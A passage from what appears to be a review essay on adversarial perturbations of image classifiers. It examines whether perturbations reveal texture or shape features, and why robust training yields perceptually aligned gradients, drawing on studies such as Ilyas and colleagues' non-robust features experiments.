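| Carlini and Wagner | 4.5% | 38.0% | 77.0% | 19.7% |
| Deepfool | 5.0% | 38.0% | 68.3% | 15.2% |

On CIFAR-10, with 66 networks, test networks recognised 63%, 46% and 21% of the averages for the same three attacks. They recognised about 10% of the single perturbations, which is chance level. The pictures resembled whole cars and birds, but for dogs they mostly showed the face. On MNIST's handwritten digits, features were often visible without averaging.

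Menn and colleagues ruled out several artificial sources of this structure. The shapes were still visible, though less distinct, when they averaged over the networks without adding noise to the photographs. The shapes also appeared with two attacks that search by trial and error instead of following gradients. One, Square attack, normally starts from a pattern of stripes, so they started it from zeros to keep the stripes out of the pictures.

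The recognisable pattern therefore seems to be in the perturbations before averaging, but it may be a small part of each. Suppose each perturbation is the sum of a shared pattern $s$ and a network-specific part $r_i$. Averaging 270 perturbations with independent $r_i$ makes the network-specific part about 16 times weaker and leaves $s$ unchanged. Even if $s$ were only a tenth as strong as $r_i$, it would be 1.6 times as strong as the network-specific part left after averaging.

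The part of a perturbation that averaging removes can also affect accuracy. ResNet-50's own perturbations from the basic iterative method reduced its accuracy to zero, but the averaged ones left it at 13%. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) proposes a measure to separate perturbations that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that don't. Averaging over many networks would tend to remove bugs specific to one of them.

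A direct control would be to split one network's perturbation into the part that matches the average perturbation from other networks and the remainder. Attacking the network with each part, and with random noise of the same sizes, would show whether the recognisable part causes the error. Menn and colleagues instead split the averaged perturbation by area. The part inside the object's outline reduced average accuracy from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack. The background part covered more of the image but reduced accuracy less, to between 61% and 69%.

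They take this as evidence that features people can identify are critical to the attack. But before the test, they set every value to the full 0.02. Where the networks disagree, as they may in the background, this turns the small values left after averaging into full-strength noise. Individual attacks could still use the background in ways that differ between networks.

The test also doesn't separate shape from texture, since the area inside an outline includes fur and scales. Averaging makes added texture harder to find. An existing outline is in the same place for every network, but if each network's attack adds stripes at different positions, the stripes will largely cancel. Averaging Gram matrices or co-occurrence counts instead of pixels would avoid this cancellation, since these statistics ignore position.

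This cancellation affects targeted attacks most, because they have to add features of a new class, which Menn and colleagues call generation. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) explains that a car's tyres are the same for every network, but there are many ways to make a car look like a plane. Menn and colleagues therefore chose closely related classes. An attack that turned a Siamese cat into a tiger made the fur more orange and the stripes stronger, and one that turned a hen into a cock enlarged and reddened the crest, so the added features included both texture and local shape. However, the team drew these perturbations greatly amplified on top of the photographs, so viewers are partly recognising the original animal.

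Attacking several networks together also seems to favour recognisable patterns. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that perturbations became more interpretable as the attack included more classifiers. The gradients of many standard networks nearly cancelled when averaged, which suggests that much of each gradient is specific to one network. The researchers had to use methods that favour directions on which the networks agree, so this selection also affects what their pictures show.

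### One perturbation for many images

In the 2020 conference paper *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues obtained structured perturbations from a single standard network. They searched for one perturbation that would make the network assign many different photographs to a chosen class. They took these photographs from a random set of 256, leaving out any of the target class. At each step of the search, they also gave extra weight to the gradient of one "seed" image. After each step, they scaled the perturbation back to a Euclidean length of at most 10, or about 6.6 brightness levels per value if spread evenly.

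A second procedure refined the pattern. It passed the perturbation through the network's convolutional layers and averaged the final feature maps to find the regions with a strong response. It multiplied the perturbation by five in those regions, set it to zero elsewhere, and then continued the attack. With VGG-16, the results included patterns resembling nails and centipedes. Similar patterns appeared with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2.

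Since the procedure used no photographs of the target class, the shape of a nail must have come from the network's weights. But the procedure affected which of the network's learned features became visible. Requiring one perturbation to work on many photographs removes anything that depends on a particular image, and the refinement removes whatever lies outside the selected regions. When Jalwana and colleagues covered the same area of every photograph with a uniform patch, the pattern formed in or near that area, so the choice of images partly determined where the pattern appeared.

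Jalwana and colleagues conclude that their pictures drastically weaken the argument that standard networks represent images differently from people. This conclusion is too strong, because a network that can recognise nails should respond to some nail-like patterns, even if ordinary attacks exploit something else. The published examples also came with their class labels, which makes a vague shape easier to recognise. Better evidence would come from asking people to name unlabelled pictures from randomly chosen classes, with and without the refinement. To find out whether ordinary attacks use these patterns, one could remove the matching part from an ordinary perturbation and check whether the network still makes the error.

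### Penalties and priors

Elliott, Law and Russell, in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, published in 2021, returned to attacks on single images but penalised changes inside the network. They argue that ordinary attacks exploit small changes that grow rapidly from layer to layer. If $M(x')$ is the score of the original class minus the highest other score, and $C^{(l)}$ is the response of layer $l$, their attack minimises

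$$(M(x')-T)^2 + \lambda' \sum_{l}\|C^{(l)}(x')-C^{(l)}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|x'-x\|_2^2$$

The target $T$ is negative, so the first term pushes the network towards another class. The second term, the perceptual penalty, discourages changes in the chosen layers, and the third keeps the perturbation short.

The picture is a blurred map of the squared changes, averaged over the three colour channels. It therefore shows where the image changed but not whether a pixel became lighter or darker. The bright areas are mostly on the object, although the changes are too small to see in the attacked image.

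Elliott and colleagues also ran the attack without the penalty as a control. The brightest point lay on the named object 85.1% of the time with the penalty and 81.2% without it, while always choosing the centre of the image scored 69.6%. When they drew a box around the bright area, the penalty reduced the error rate from 46% to 43%. The penalty therefore improved the localisation, but much of it was already present in an ordinary Euclidean perturbation and became visible through squaring and blurring.

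They also replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting with the last layers. As they randomised more layers, the bright areas spread to other objects and highly textured regions, and eventually mostly disappeared. The maps therefore depend on what the network has learned. But the intermediate results show that a picture can highlight texture even when the layers that distinguish the classes no longer work. The same test would be useful for the averaged perturbations of Menn and colleagues, which might resemble the photograph partly because of early layers that respond to any edge.

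With the network intact, the penalised maps highlighted the textured interiors of objects more than their edges, which Elliott and colleagues connect to texture bias. This is suggestive, but the penalty favours pixels that can change the class without changing the intermediate layers much, and an ordinary attack may not rely on those pixels. A change inside a textured area also does not necessarily alter its texture statistics. One could measure how much of the perturbation falls on edges and how much on interiors, with and without the penalty, before any blurring.

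A prior, or built-in preference for some kinds of image, can affect the appearance even more. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) adjusted images until CLIP, the model trained on images and captions, matched them to a written description. Adjusting the pixels directly produced noise-like patterns. Using three CLIP models with randomly shifted and noisy copies of the image gave some structure. The image looked natural only when they also built it as a sum of grids, from a single cell up to 224 by 224, and adjusted all the grids together.

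The grids contain no information about volcanoes, so the recognisable volcano in one of Fort and Whitaker's pictures came from CLIP. But much of the smoothness came from the grids. Fort and Whitaker also point out that strength falls with increasing frequency as it does in photographs. This is weaker evidence about CLIP, because a sum of random grids of these sizes would also be strongest at low frequencies.

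The attack in *StyleAT* (2026) searches a latent space, a set of coordinates for generating images, instead of changing pixels directly. Its main directions of change against a face-recognition network included older skin, different lighting and a turned head. Which changes fool the network depends on the network itself, but they look like changes to a face partly because they come from the latent space.

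The opposite comparison keeps the drawing method fixed and changes the network. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) reports that the same attack produced noise-like patterns on an ordinary network and readable images on a network that processes images at several resolutions to resist attacks. Because the attack was the same, the difference must come from the networks.

### Which internal features does a perturbation disturb?

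In *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, Coppola and Lee (2024) examined the perturbation's effect on the first layer instead of drawing the perturbation itself. They ran the clean and the attacked image through the same network, then replaced some of the clean feature maps, or channels, with the attacked ones and let the rest of the network process the mixture. If the answer changed, the attacked channels were enough to cause the error.

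The first network was a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, with 16 channels in its first layer, and the attack was a strong version of PGD at 8/255. On images that the network had classified correctly, replacing one channel reduced accuracy by up to 19 percentage points. Replacing one particular set of three channels reduced it by 98 points, although most of the 560 possible sets of three had little effect. With an EfficientNetV2 on Imagenette, replacing some sets of four channels out of 32 reduced accuracy by more than half.

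When Coppola and Lee measured the change in class scores, two other attacks on the ResNet-20 gave nearly the same ranking of channels. But these attacks greatly reduced accuracy only when almost all the channels came from the attacked image, so the damage isn't always confined to a few features.

The harmful channels tended to have filters with large weights, which amplify any change in the image, so their ranking may reflect general sensitivity more than anything specific to the attack. Replacing channels with versions disturbed by random noise of equal size would test this. Even if the ranking is specific to attacks, the first-layer filters of such a network usually cover only three by three pixels, and an edge detector of that size responds to both a cat's outline and the hairs of its coat. A similar experiment on deeper channels that respond to known textures or shapes could be more informative.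 It should also test the reverse by restoring the clean version of those channels in an attacked image, to see whether the error depends on them.

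## Why do robust models produce structured perturbations?

A single perturbation computed on an adversarially trained model can look like part of another animal, without the averaging or extra penalties that standard models need. The reason is less clear. The model may rely on shape instead of texture, or the training may have removed noise from the gradient without changing which cues the model uses.

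### Parts of another class

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared standard and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. The adversarially trained networks' input gradients followed edges and other visible features of the object, while the standard networks' gradients looked like noise. The researchers only clipped extreme gradient values and rescaled the rest, so elaborate processing can't explain the difference.

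They then ran PGD with a very large budget. The attack was untargeted, so it only raised the loss for the true class. Against a robust network, it often produced an image that looked like an example of another class, whereas against a standard network it produced a noisy version of the original.

The Euclidean budgets were 4.7 for CIFAR-10 and 40 for Restricted ImageNet, which are 15 and 40 times the budgets used in training. Spread evenly, they change each value by about 22 levels in a CIFAR-10 image and 26 in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that changes this large can alter an image's true class. The pictures therefore show the result of following the loss over a long distance, which may differ from what an attack at 8/255 does. Size alone doesn't explain the structure, though, since the same budgets gave only noise with standard networks. The evidence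 consists of example pictures, with no test of how often people recognise the new class.

### Why adversarial training drops weak features

A linear classifier shows how training could have this effect. Suppose there are two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and the classifier answers with the sign of $w \cdot x$. The margin $y\,w \cdot x$ is positive when the answer is right. As in the earlier linear example, the most damaging attack moves every number by $\varepsilon$ against its weight:

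$$\min_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} y\,w \cdot (x+\delta) = y\,w \cdot x - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Every weight therefore has a cost of $\varepsilon |w_i|$, however useful its feature is.

Now suppose one feature has a mean of 1 in class $+1$, and 100 others have a mean of 0.05, with the signs reversed in the other class. If every weight is 1, the strong feature contributes 1 to the average margin and the weak group contributes 5. With a budget of 0.1, the attack lowers the strong feature's contribution to 0.9 and the weak group's from 5 to −5. The total falls from 6 to −4.1, so the classifier is usually wrong.

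Adversarial training looks for weights that do well after the attack. If it gives each weak feature a weight of $v \ge 0$, the group contributes

$$100\,v\,(0.05 - 0.1) = -5v$$

and the best choice is $v = 0$. A negative weight would be worse still. Once the weak weights are zero, the attack gains nothing by changing those features, and the perturbation appears only where the strong feature lies. If the weak features are scattered grain and the strong one is an outline, the picture changes from noise to an outline.

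The attack budget determines which features a robust model keeps. At a budget of 0.04, the weak group would still contribute 1 after the attack, slightly more than the strong feature's 0.96, so the model would benefit from keeping it.

Tsipras and colleagues prove a similar result for a model with random variation. Its strong feature matches the class 95% of the time, and each of its many weak features has a small mean and a lot of noise. Together the weak features identify the class almost perfectly, so standard training relies on them. The resulting linear classifier is right more than 99% of the time on clean inputs, but less than 1% of the time under an attack with a maximum size of twice the weak features' mean. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight and achieves 95% accuracy both with and without the attack.

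They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Adversarial training reduced the sum of absolute weights from 41.1 to 13.7 and raised accuracy on attacked test images from 15% to 75%. The published figures must contain an error, because they give the adversarially trained classifier only 70% accuracy on clean test images, and an attack cannot improve accuracy. In another experiment, ordinary training on only the pixels most strongly correlated with the class gave better robustness than adversarial training, so removing weak features was enough to make the classifier robust, at least for this simple task.

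Other researchers dispute what the theoretical model implies about accuracy. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification, because the classes in standard image sets are far enough apart for a classifier to achieve both. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in the model doesn't produce proper adversarial examples by its own definition. In the case it discusses, the strong feature already points to the wrong class and the attack makes the weak one do the same, so even someone who knew how the data arose would choose the wrong class. These objections don't affect the explanation of the pictures, which only requires that training drop features the attack can reverse.

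### Strong features are not always shapes

Whether an attack can reverse a feature in a photograph depends largely on the feature's contrast. If two hairs in a cat's coat differ in brightness by 10 levels, an attack at 8/255 can make the darker hair the lighter one, because it can change the difference by up to 16 levels. The same attack can't reverse an outline where the brightness changes by 140 levels.

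By the same reasoning, a zebra's stripes would survive even though they are a texture, because the black and white bands differ by far more than 16 levels. A dark shape against an almost equally dark background could disappear. So the linear model predicts a preference for high contrast and large patterns, which favours shape in many photographs but not all.

If the attack has a Euclidean budget instead, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by $\varepsilon \|w\|_2$, and training can keep weak features as a group. The 100 weak features in the example have a combined mean of length $0.05\sqrt{100} = 0.5$, well above a Euclidean budget of 0.1, so training would keep them. The robust networks of Tsipras and colleagues gave recognisable pictures with both kinds of budget. Dropping individually weak features is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

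### Tests on stylised and shuffled images

If robust networks rely more on shape, they should do better than standard ones when an image loses its texture and worse when it loses its shape. Zhang and Zhu tested this with ResNet-18 networks on Caltech-256 and Tiny ImageNet. They replaced textures by style transfer and disrupted shape by cutting images into patches and shuffling them.

They used CIFAR-10 only for a third test, which increased the saturation of the images, in the sense of pushing brightness values towards black or white. For a value $v$ between 0 and 1 and a saturation level $p$, the new value is

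$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{sign}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p}$$

A level of 2 leaves the image unchanged, and a level of 1,024 makes it almost purely black and white in each colour channel.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, so the researchers added a useful control, a standard network whose training left it with similarly low accuracy. The table shows how many of the images that each network had classified correctly it still got right after the change. The robust network trained at 8/255:

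| Images | Standard | Standard, underfitted | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256, stylised | 16.8% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| Caltech-256, 16 shuffled patches | 51.5% | 33.4% | 20.1% |
| Caltech-256, saturation 1,024 | 20.0% | 23.1% | 51.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, stylised | 7.3% | 7.2% | 18.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 16 shuffled patches | 24.9% | 23.6% | 16.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, saturation 1,024 | 1.9% | 2.7% | 34.0% |
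| CIFAR-10, saturation 1,024 | 31.1% | 26.1% | 64.6% |

The results differ in the direction we would expect from a shift towards shape, and lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the difference. But on stylised Caltech-256 images, the robust network was only three percentage points more accurate than the standard network and still misclassified four out of five.

The gain also had little connection with robustness. On Caltech-256, a network trained at 1/255 classified just 1.7% of images correctly under a PGD attack at 8/255, yet it still classified 22.1% of the stylised images correctly, more than the network trained at 8/255. On Tiny ImageNet, a network trained on single fast gradient steps had essentially no resistance to PGD, but it still classified about 15% of the stylised images correctly, roughly twice as many as the standard network. These results fit the earlier finding that reducing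 texture bias does not by itself make a network robust.

In *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on ImageNet images perturbed by fast gradient steps, which changed each pixel by at most 0.005, or about 1.3 brightness levels. On stylised ImageNet images, this training raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 6.9% to 11.1% and AlexNet's from 4.2% to 5.1%, but both did worse than their standard versions on ordinary images.

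Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, trained three architectures against seven-step PGD attacks with a Euclidean budget of 3. On cue-conflict images, the average share of shape answers rose from 24.6% to 67.1%. They also altered ordinary ImageNet photographs that both versions of a network classified correctly. The table gives each network's accuracy on the altered images. The shuffling figure is an average over grids of 4, 16 and 64 patches:

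| Network | Shuffled | Stylised | Black and white | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, standard | 34.6% | 6.3% | 20.1% | 7.7% |
| AlexNet, robust | 16.9% | 9.1% | 35.3% | 9.3% |
| GoogLeNet, standard | 49.7% | 13.7% | 43.5% | 10.2% |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 31.2% | 12.5% | 44.6% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 58.0% | 10.7% | 17.0% | 4.0% |
| ResNet-50, robust | 34.5% | 15.6% | 53.9% | 22.3% |

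Chen and colleagues write that the robust networks did better on all three kinds of image without texture, but the robust GoogLeNet did slightly worse on stylised ones. The silhouettes are the strongest evidence for shape because they contain only an outline. GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 improved greatly on them, while AlexNet hardly improved. Even the best robust network failed on three quarters of the silhouettes, so it can't rely on outlines the way people do.

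Adversarial training did not significantly shift results on REFINED-BIAS, which suggests that it has more effect on which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict than on how well the network recognises either cue.

### Contrast and frequency as rival explanations

Several of these tests change contrast as well as texture or shape. Saturation removes faint texture from very bright and very dark areas, but it strengthens texture near middle grey. At level 1,024, neighbouring values of 0.49 and 0.51 become roughly 0.004 and 0.996, so a faint grain turns into black and white speckle. A standard network might fail because of this speckle, while a robust network that ignores fine grain and responds to high contrast would do well whether the remaining patterns are outlines or bold textures. Contrast could also affect results on the black and white images of Chen and colleagues.

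Lowering the saturation, which pushes all values towards grey, removes this advantage. On CIFAR-10 at saturation level 0.5, Zhang and Zhu's standard network kept 56% of its correct answers and the robust one kept 47%. The contours were fainter but in the same places, so a network that relied on shape regardless of contrast should have kept at least as large a share as the standard one.

Shuffling also creates false edges, which are a similar problem. If a robust network relies more on strong edges, the false ones may cause more errors in it than in a standard network. Its larger loss would then be due partly to the false edges and partly to the missing outline.

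Zhang and Zhu found the largest difference between robust and standard networks when they filtered Caltech-256 images by frequency. With the high frequencies removed, a PGD-trained robust network kept 71.1% of its correct answers and the standard network kept 15.8%. With the low frequencies removed, the robust network kept only 3.6% and the standard one 16.5%. They interpret this as further evidence that the robust network relies more on shape, reasoning that texture is mainly high-frequency and contours are mainly low-frequency.

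The second result doesn't fit well with a preference for contours. Removing low frequencies from an image usually leaves a faint line drawing that still shows the outlines. The robust network might miss these outlines because they are faint or because it needs the broad light and dark areas inside them. Either way, the experiment is stronger evidence for a dependence on coarse patterns than for a dependence on shape.

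Itazuri and colleagues found no such advantage for their robust networks under Gaussian blur, which also weakens high frequencies. As the blur increased, the standard networks kept about the same lead. The robust networks overtook them only under repeated median filtering, which removes fine detail but preserves strong edges, so this result is better evidence that robust networks rely on contours. The two studies probably disagree because of the training budget, which was very small in this one, but they also used different images and filters.

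Reversing the colours of ImageNet photographs gives a cleaner comparison than blurring them, because it leaves every contour in place with the same contrast. Itazuri and colleagues found that this reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.8% to 32.4%, and the robust one's from 71.5% to 23.3%. So the robust network depended at least as much as the standard one did on colour, or on which side of an edge is lighter.

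### What changes inside the network

Chen and colleagues also measured the roughness of the filters by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights. After adversarial training, the average fell from 110.2 to 63.6 in AlexNet and from 36.5 to 22.8 in GoogLeNet, but rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18.4 to 20.0. Gaussian noise added to photographs passed through the first layer of the standard AlexNet but barely changed the roughness of the robust AlexNet's feature maps.

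A smooth filter averages over neighbouring pixels, so changes that alternate from pixel to pixel cancel out. The gradient returns to the image through the same weights, so smooth early filters also tend to produce smooth perturbations. This may help explain why Yin and colleagues found that perturbations of adversarially trained models were concentrated at low frequencies. But the robust ResNet-50's filters weren't smoother overall, so smooth filters can't be the general explanation.

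The team used Network Dissection to find out what individual channels detect. It compares the areas where a channel responds with areas that people have labelled as one of about 1,400 concepts, such as "dog", "sky" or "zigzagged". Despite its shape bias, the robust GoogLeNet had 34% more texture detectors and 102% more colour detectors than the standard version, as well as 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer part detectors. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer channels that detected dogs and 40 more that detected sky.

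A label such as "texture" doesn't show how the network uses a channel, so Chen and colleagues switched off one channel at a time and counted how many cue-conflict images the network then classified differently. In the standard AlexNet, switching off texture channels changed nearly twice as many texture-based classifications as shape-based ones. In the robust version, the two numbers were about equal. One channel in the standard AlexNet, which the method had labelled "spiralled", responded to wheels and clocks. Switching it off changed 18 shape-based classifications and 22 texture-based ones.

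A channel that responds to a repeated local pattern can help a network recognise a shape. A robust network might combine such responses into an outline in its later layers. Stripes or curves in a perturbation may therefore change the evidence for either texture or shape, which limits what pictures of perturbations can show.

### Gradients that follow the data

Researchers call gradients with recognisable structure "perceptually aligned". Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain this structure without mentioning texture or shape. They treat natural images, which make up a tiny part of all possible pixel grids, as a curved surface, or manifold. Small steps along the manifold turn one plausible image into another, while steps off it add patterns that never occur in photographs.

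In the earlier example, two pixels always have the same value, and a classifier can give them weights of 10 and −9 or 0.5 and 0.5. An attack can move the pixels in opposite directions, which takes the image off the manifold. The absolute weights sum to 19 for the uneven pair and 1 for the even pair, so an attack with the same per-pixel limit can change the output of the classifier with uneven weights 19 times as much. Adversarial training therefore strongly favours the even weights.

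The bright dot beside a dark one then disappears from the gradient picture, but the two classifiers use the same information in the data. In this simple case, the perturbation becomes smoother while the reliance on texture or shape doesn't change.

Srinivas and colleagues make the idea precise by comparing the effects of small random noise $u$ with those of its off-manifold part, $u_{\text{off}}$. For a model output $f$,

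$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2} \approx \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

The right-hand side is the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. If the model barely reacts to off-manifold noise, this share must be small. This relation follows almost directly from the definition of a gradient, so we still need to explain why robust training makes the model insensitive to such noise.

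Their main argument is that a gradient penalty discourages sensitivity in every direction, but classification requires sensitivity only to some changes along the manifold, such as those that turn a cat into a dog. A model loses no accuracy by ignoring changes off the manifold, because they never occur in the data, so training reduces that part of the gradient first. They note that this is not a rigorous proof for neural networks.

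### Structure without adversarial attacks

If the explanation is correct, other methods that make a model less sensitive should also produce structured gradients. Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on gradient size, with random noise (randomised smoothing), or with Euclidean PGD attacks. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images. They then measured how much each classifier's output changed when noise moved an image along the manifold or off it.

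All three methods gave the same pattern. With little regularisation, the classifiers were more sensitive to changes off the manifold than to changes along it. Stronger regularisation first reduced the off-manifold sensitivity. Once it was strong enough to reduce sensitivity along the manifold too, accuracy fell sharply.

To measure the structure, they compared each gradient with the output of a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. This output estimates the score, the direction that would make an image more typical of its class. Similarity rose as training became stronger, peaked at a moderate strength and then declined. Networks trained on a 64-pixel version of ImageNet showed the same pattern. Structured gradients therefore do not require adversarial attacks, and stronger robust training does not always produce more structure.

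The type of attack used in training also matters. Zhang and Zhu trained a network against small spatial distortions instead of pixel changes. It resisted PGD no better than a standard network, and its gradient maps differed from those of the PGD-trained network. This makes sense if structure comes from removing sensitivity to unnatural pixel patterns, which spatial distortions hardly produce.

The measure of structure cannot separate shape from texture. Adjusting the outline or sharpening the stripes could make an image more typical of a tiger, and the score counts both. The comparison uses the internal responses of AlexNet, which is biased toward texture. The diffusion model also worked at noise levels that would hide much of the fine detail, so the measure probably gives higher scores to coarse structure, whether shape or texture.

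Srinivas and colleagues also propose that aligned gradients highlight only the part of an image that carries information about the class. They added a letter "A" to handwritten digits as a distractor. The standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter. But they had designed the test so that the letter carried no information about the digit. They point out that in a large and varied set of photographs the background may also predict the class, so even the best possible classifier's gradient could highlight it.

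### Do aligned gradients make a model robust?

Srinivas and colleagues cite work by Ganz and others in which training a model to have approximately aligned gradients made it more robust. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) summarises the evidence as a connection in both directions between robustness and aligned gradients. In its experiments, which used gradients to reconstruct training images, reconstructions from more robust models generally had more recognisable structure.

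However, alignment does not guarantee robustness. Two linear classifiers with the same weights but different thresholds have identical gradients, yet the boundary of one may lie so close to an image that a tiny change crosses it. The picture shows the direction in which the classifier is sensitive, but robustness also depends on the image's distance from the boundary and the size of the gradient.

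*DeepDefense* (2025) claims that aligning gradients with features implies robustness, but only to perturbations at right angles to the input. This is because, if the gradient points along the input, a small step at right angles to the input leaves the loss unchanged to first order. An ordinary attack can move along the gradient instead.

A noisy picture is weak evidence that a standard model uses meaningless features, just as a clear one is weak evidence that a robust model uses shapes. According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its loss and accuracy stay the same. For example, adding the same function of the image to every class score changes the gradient of each score but not the probabilities. This doesn't affect the gradient of the loss, but that gradient can still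 vary in the way the two equal pixels illustrate.

Robust models may also be much less like human vision than their perturbations suggest. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compared the main directions of variation in natural images with those in each model's "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of inputs that the model assigns to a class. The two agreed no better than chance for standard models and only slightly better for the most robust ones. A robust model's gradient can thus look sensible near a photograph even though the model also assigns a great many inputs that look nothing like photographs to the class.

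A direct test of whether structured perturbations imply reliance on shape would use classes that differ only in texture, such as patches of bark, gravel and fur with no outlines. If adversarial training on these images also replaced noisy gradients with recognisable grain and hair, then structured perturbations would not require shape features. Another test would take networks trained with PGD, random noise and gradient penalties, match them on how clear their gradients look, and compare their accuracy on silhouettes. If accuracy differed widely, the clarity of a network's gradients would be a poor guide to how much it relies on shape.

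## Do perturbations use real patterns in the data or faults of the model?

A network can learn to classify clean images from adversarial perturbations alone, so ordinary perturbations contain patterns that predict the class in real photographs. But some perturbations fool a network without containing any such pattern, and nobody has measured how much of an ordinary perturbation consists of these patterns. There would be little point in asking whether perturbations use texture if they only exploited faults in one model, but texture could be one of the patterns in the data that they use.

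### Useful and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues scale each feature, a function $f$ of the image, so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the class on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the permitted set $\Delta$:

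$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature is non-robust if it fails the second condition even with $\gamma = 0$, which means an attack can make it point to the wrong class on average. Suppose a measure of furriness averages 0.8 for cats and −0.8 for cars. If an attack can shift it by 0.3, its average agreement with the correct class falls to 0.5 and the feature is robust. If the attack can shift it by 1, the average agreement falls to −0.2 and the feature is non-robust. Whether a texture is a robust feature can therefore depend on the perturbation budget.

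### Removing features from the training images

To test whether the data contain both kinds of feature, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets. For one of them, they wanted images in which only the features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 would predict the class. Let $g(x)$ be the values in the layer just before that network's class scores. For each training image $x$, they started from another image chosen at random and adjusted its pixels to minimise

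$$\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

The result $x_r$ received the label of $x$. Whatever remained of the starting image should not predict this label, because they had chosen that image at random. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard ResNet-50. They then trained new networks in the ordinary way and tested them on real CIFAR-10 images, clean and under attacks with a limited Euclidean length:

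| Training | Clean | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, images matched to the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, images matched to the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training produced some robustness when only the images were changed, so vulnerability depends partly on the data. But the new network was much less robust than the adversarially trained one, so vulnerability doesn't seem to depend only on the data.

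### Learning from wrong labels

In the better-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image, perturbed the image until a standard ResNet-50 assigned it to that class, and then changed the label to match. For example, a photograph of a dog with a faint perturbation towards "cat" became a training example labelled "cat". The perturbations had a maximum Euclidean length of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet. If spread evenly, a perturbation of maximum length would change each pixel value by about two brightness levels in either dataset.

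In one version they picked the target at random. In the other they always moved to the next class in a fixed order, so every dog, for example, had the same wrong label. They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on clean photographs with the correct labels:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
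| Perturbed, shifted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets, the visible object provides almost no information about the label, so the network has to learn from the perturbation. If the perturbations only exploited quirks of the first ResNet-50, a new network could still learn to recognise them, but this wouldn't help it classify clean photographs. To recognise clean photographs of cats, the new network must have learned something from the "cat" perturbations that also occurs in real cats.

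Alternatively, the perturbation may add a faint but robust trace of a cat. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Goh found that such "robust feature leakage" could explain a small amount of accuracy with random targets. The shifted targets guard against this because the visible object predicts the label perfectly in training but predicts the wrong one in the test. A network that relied on the visible object would score close to zero. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 43.7% of test images correctly and gave 16.2% the shifted label.

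Ilyas and colleagues also made the perturbations with a robust network. This reversed the result, with 5.8% of answers correct and 65.5% shifted. So the useful patterns came from attacking a standard network, not from the relabelling procedure.

In Restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes belong to the group "dog", so a network could score 58% by always answering "dog" if each class contributed equally many test photographs. Training on the relabelled sets doesn't teach a network to do this, because random targets make all nine labels about equally common and shifting the labels turns the many dogs into "cats".

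The results also fit the fact that perturbations transfer between networks. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted set, the original ResNet-50's perturbations more often fooled the architectures that learned more from the set. They take this as evidence that the networks use the same non-robust features. But some architectures may resemble ResNet-50 more than others do, which could increase both learning and transfer.

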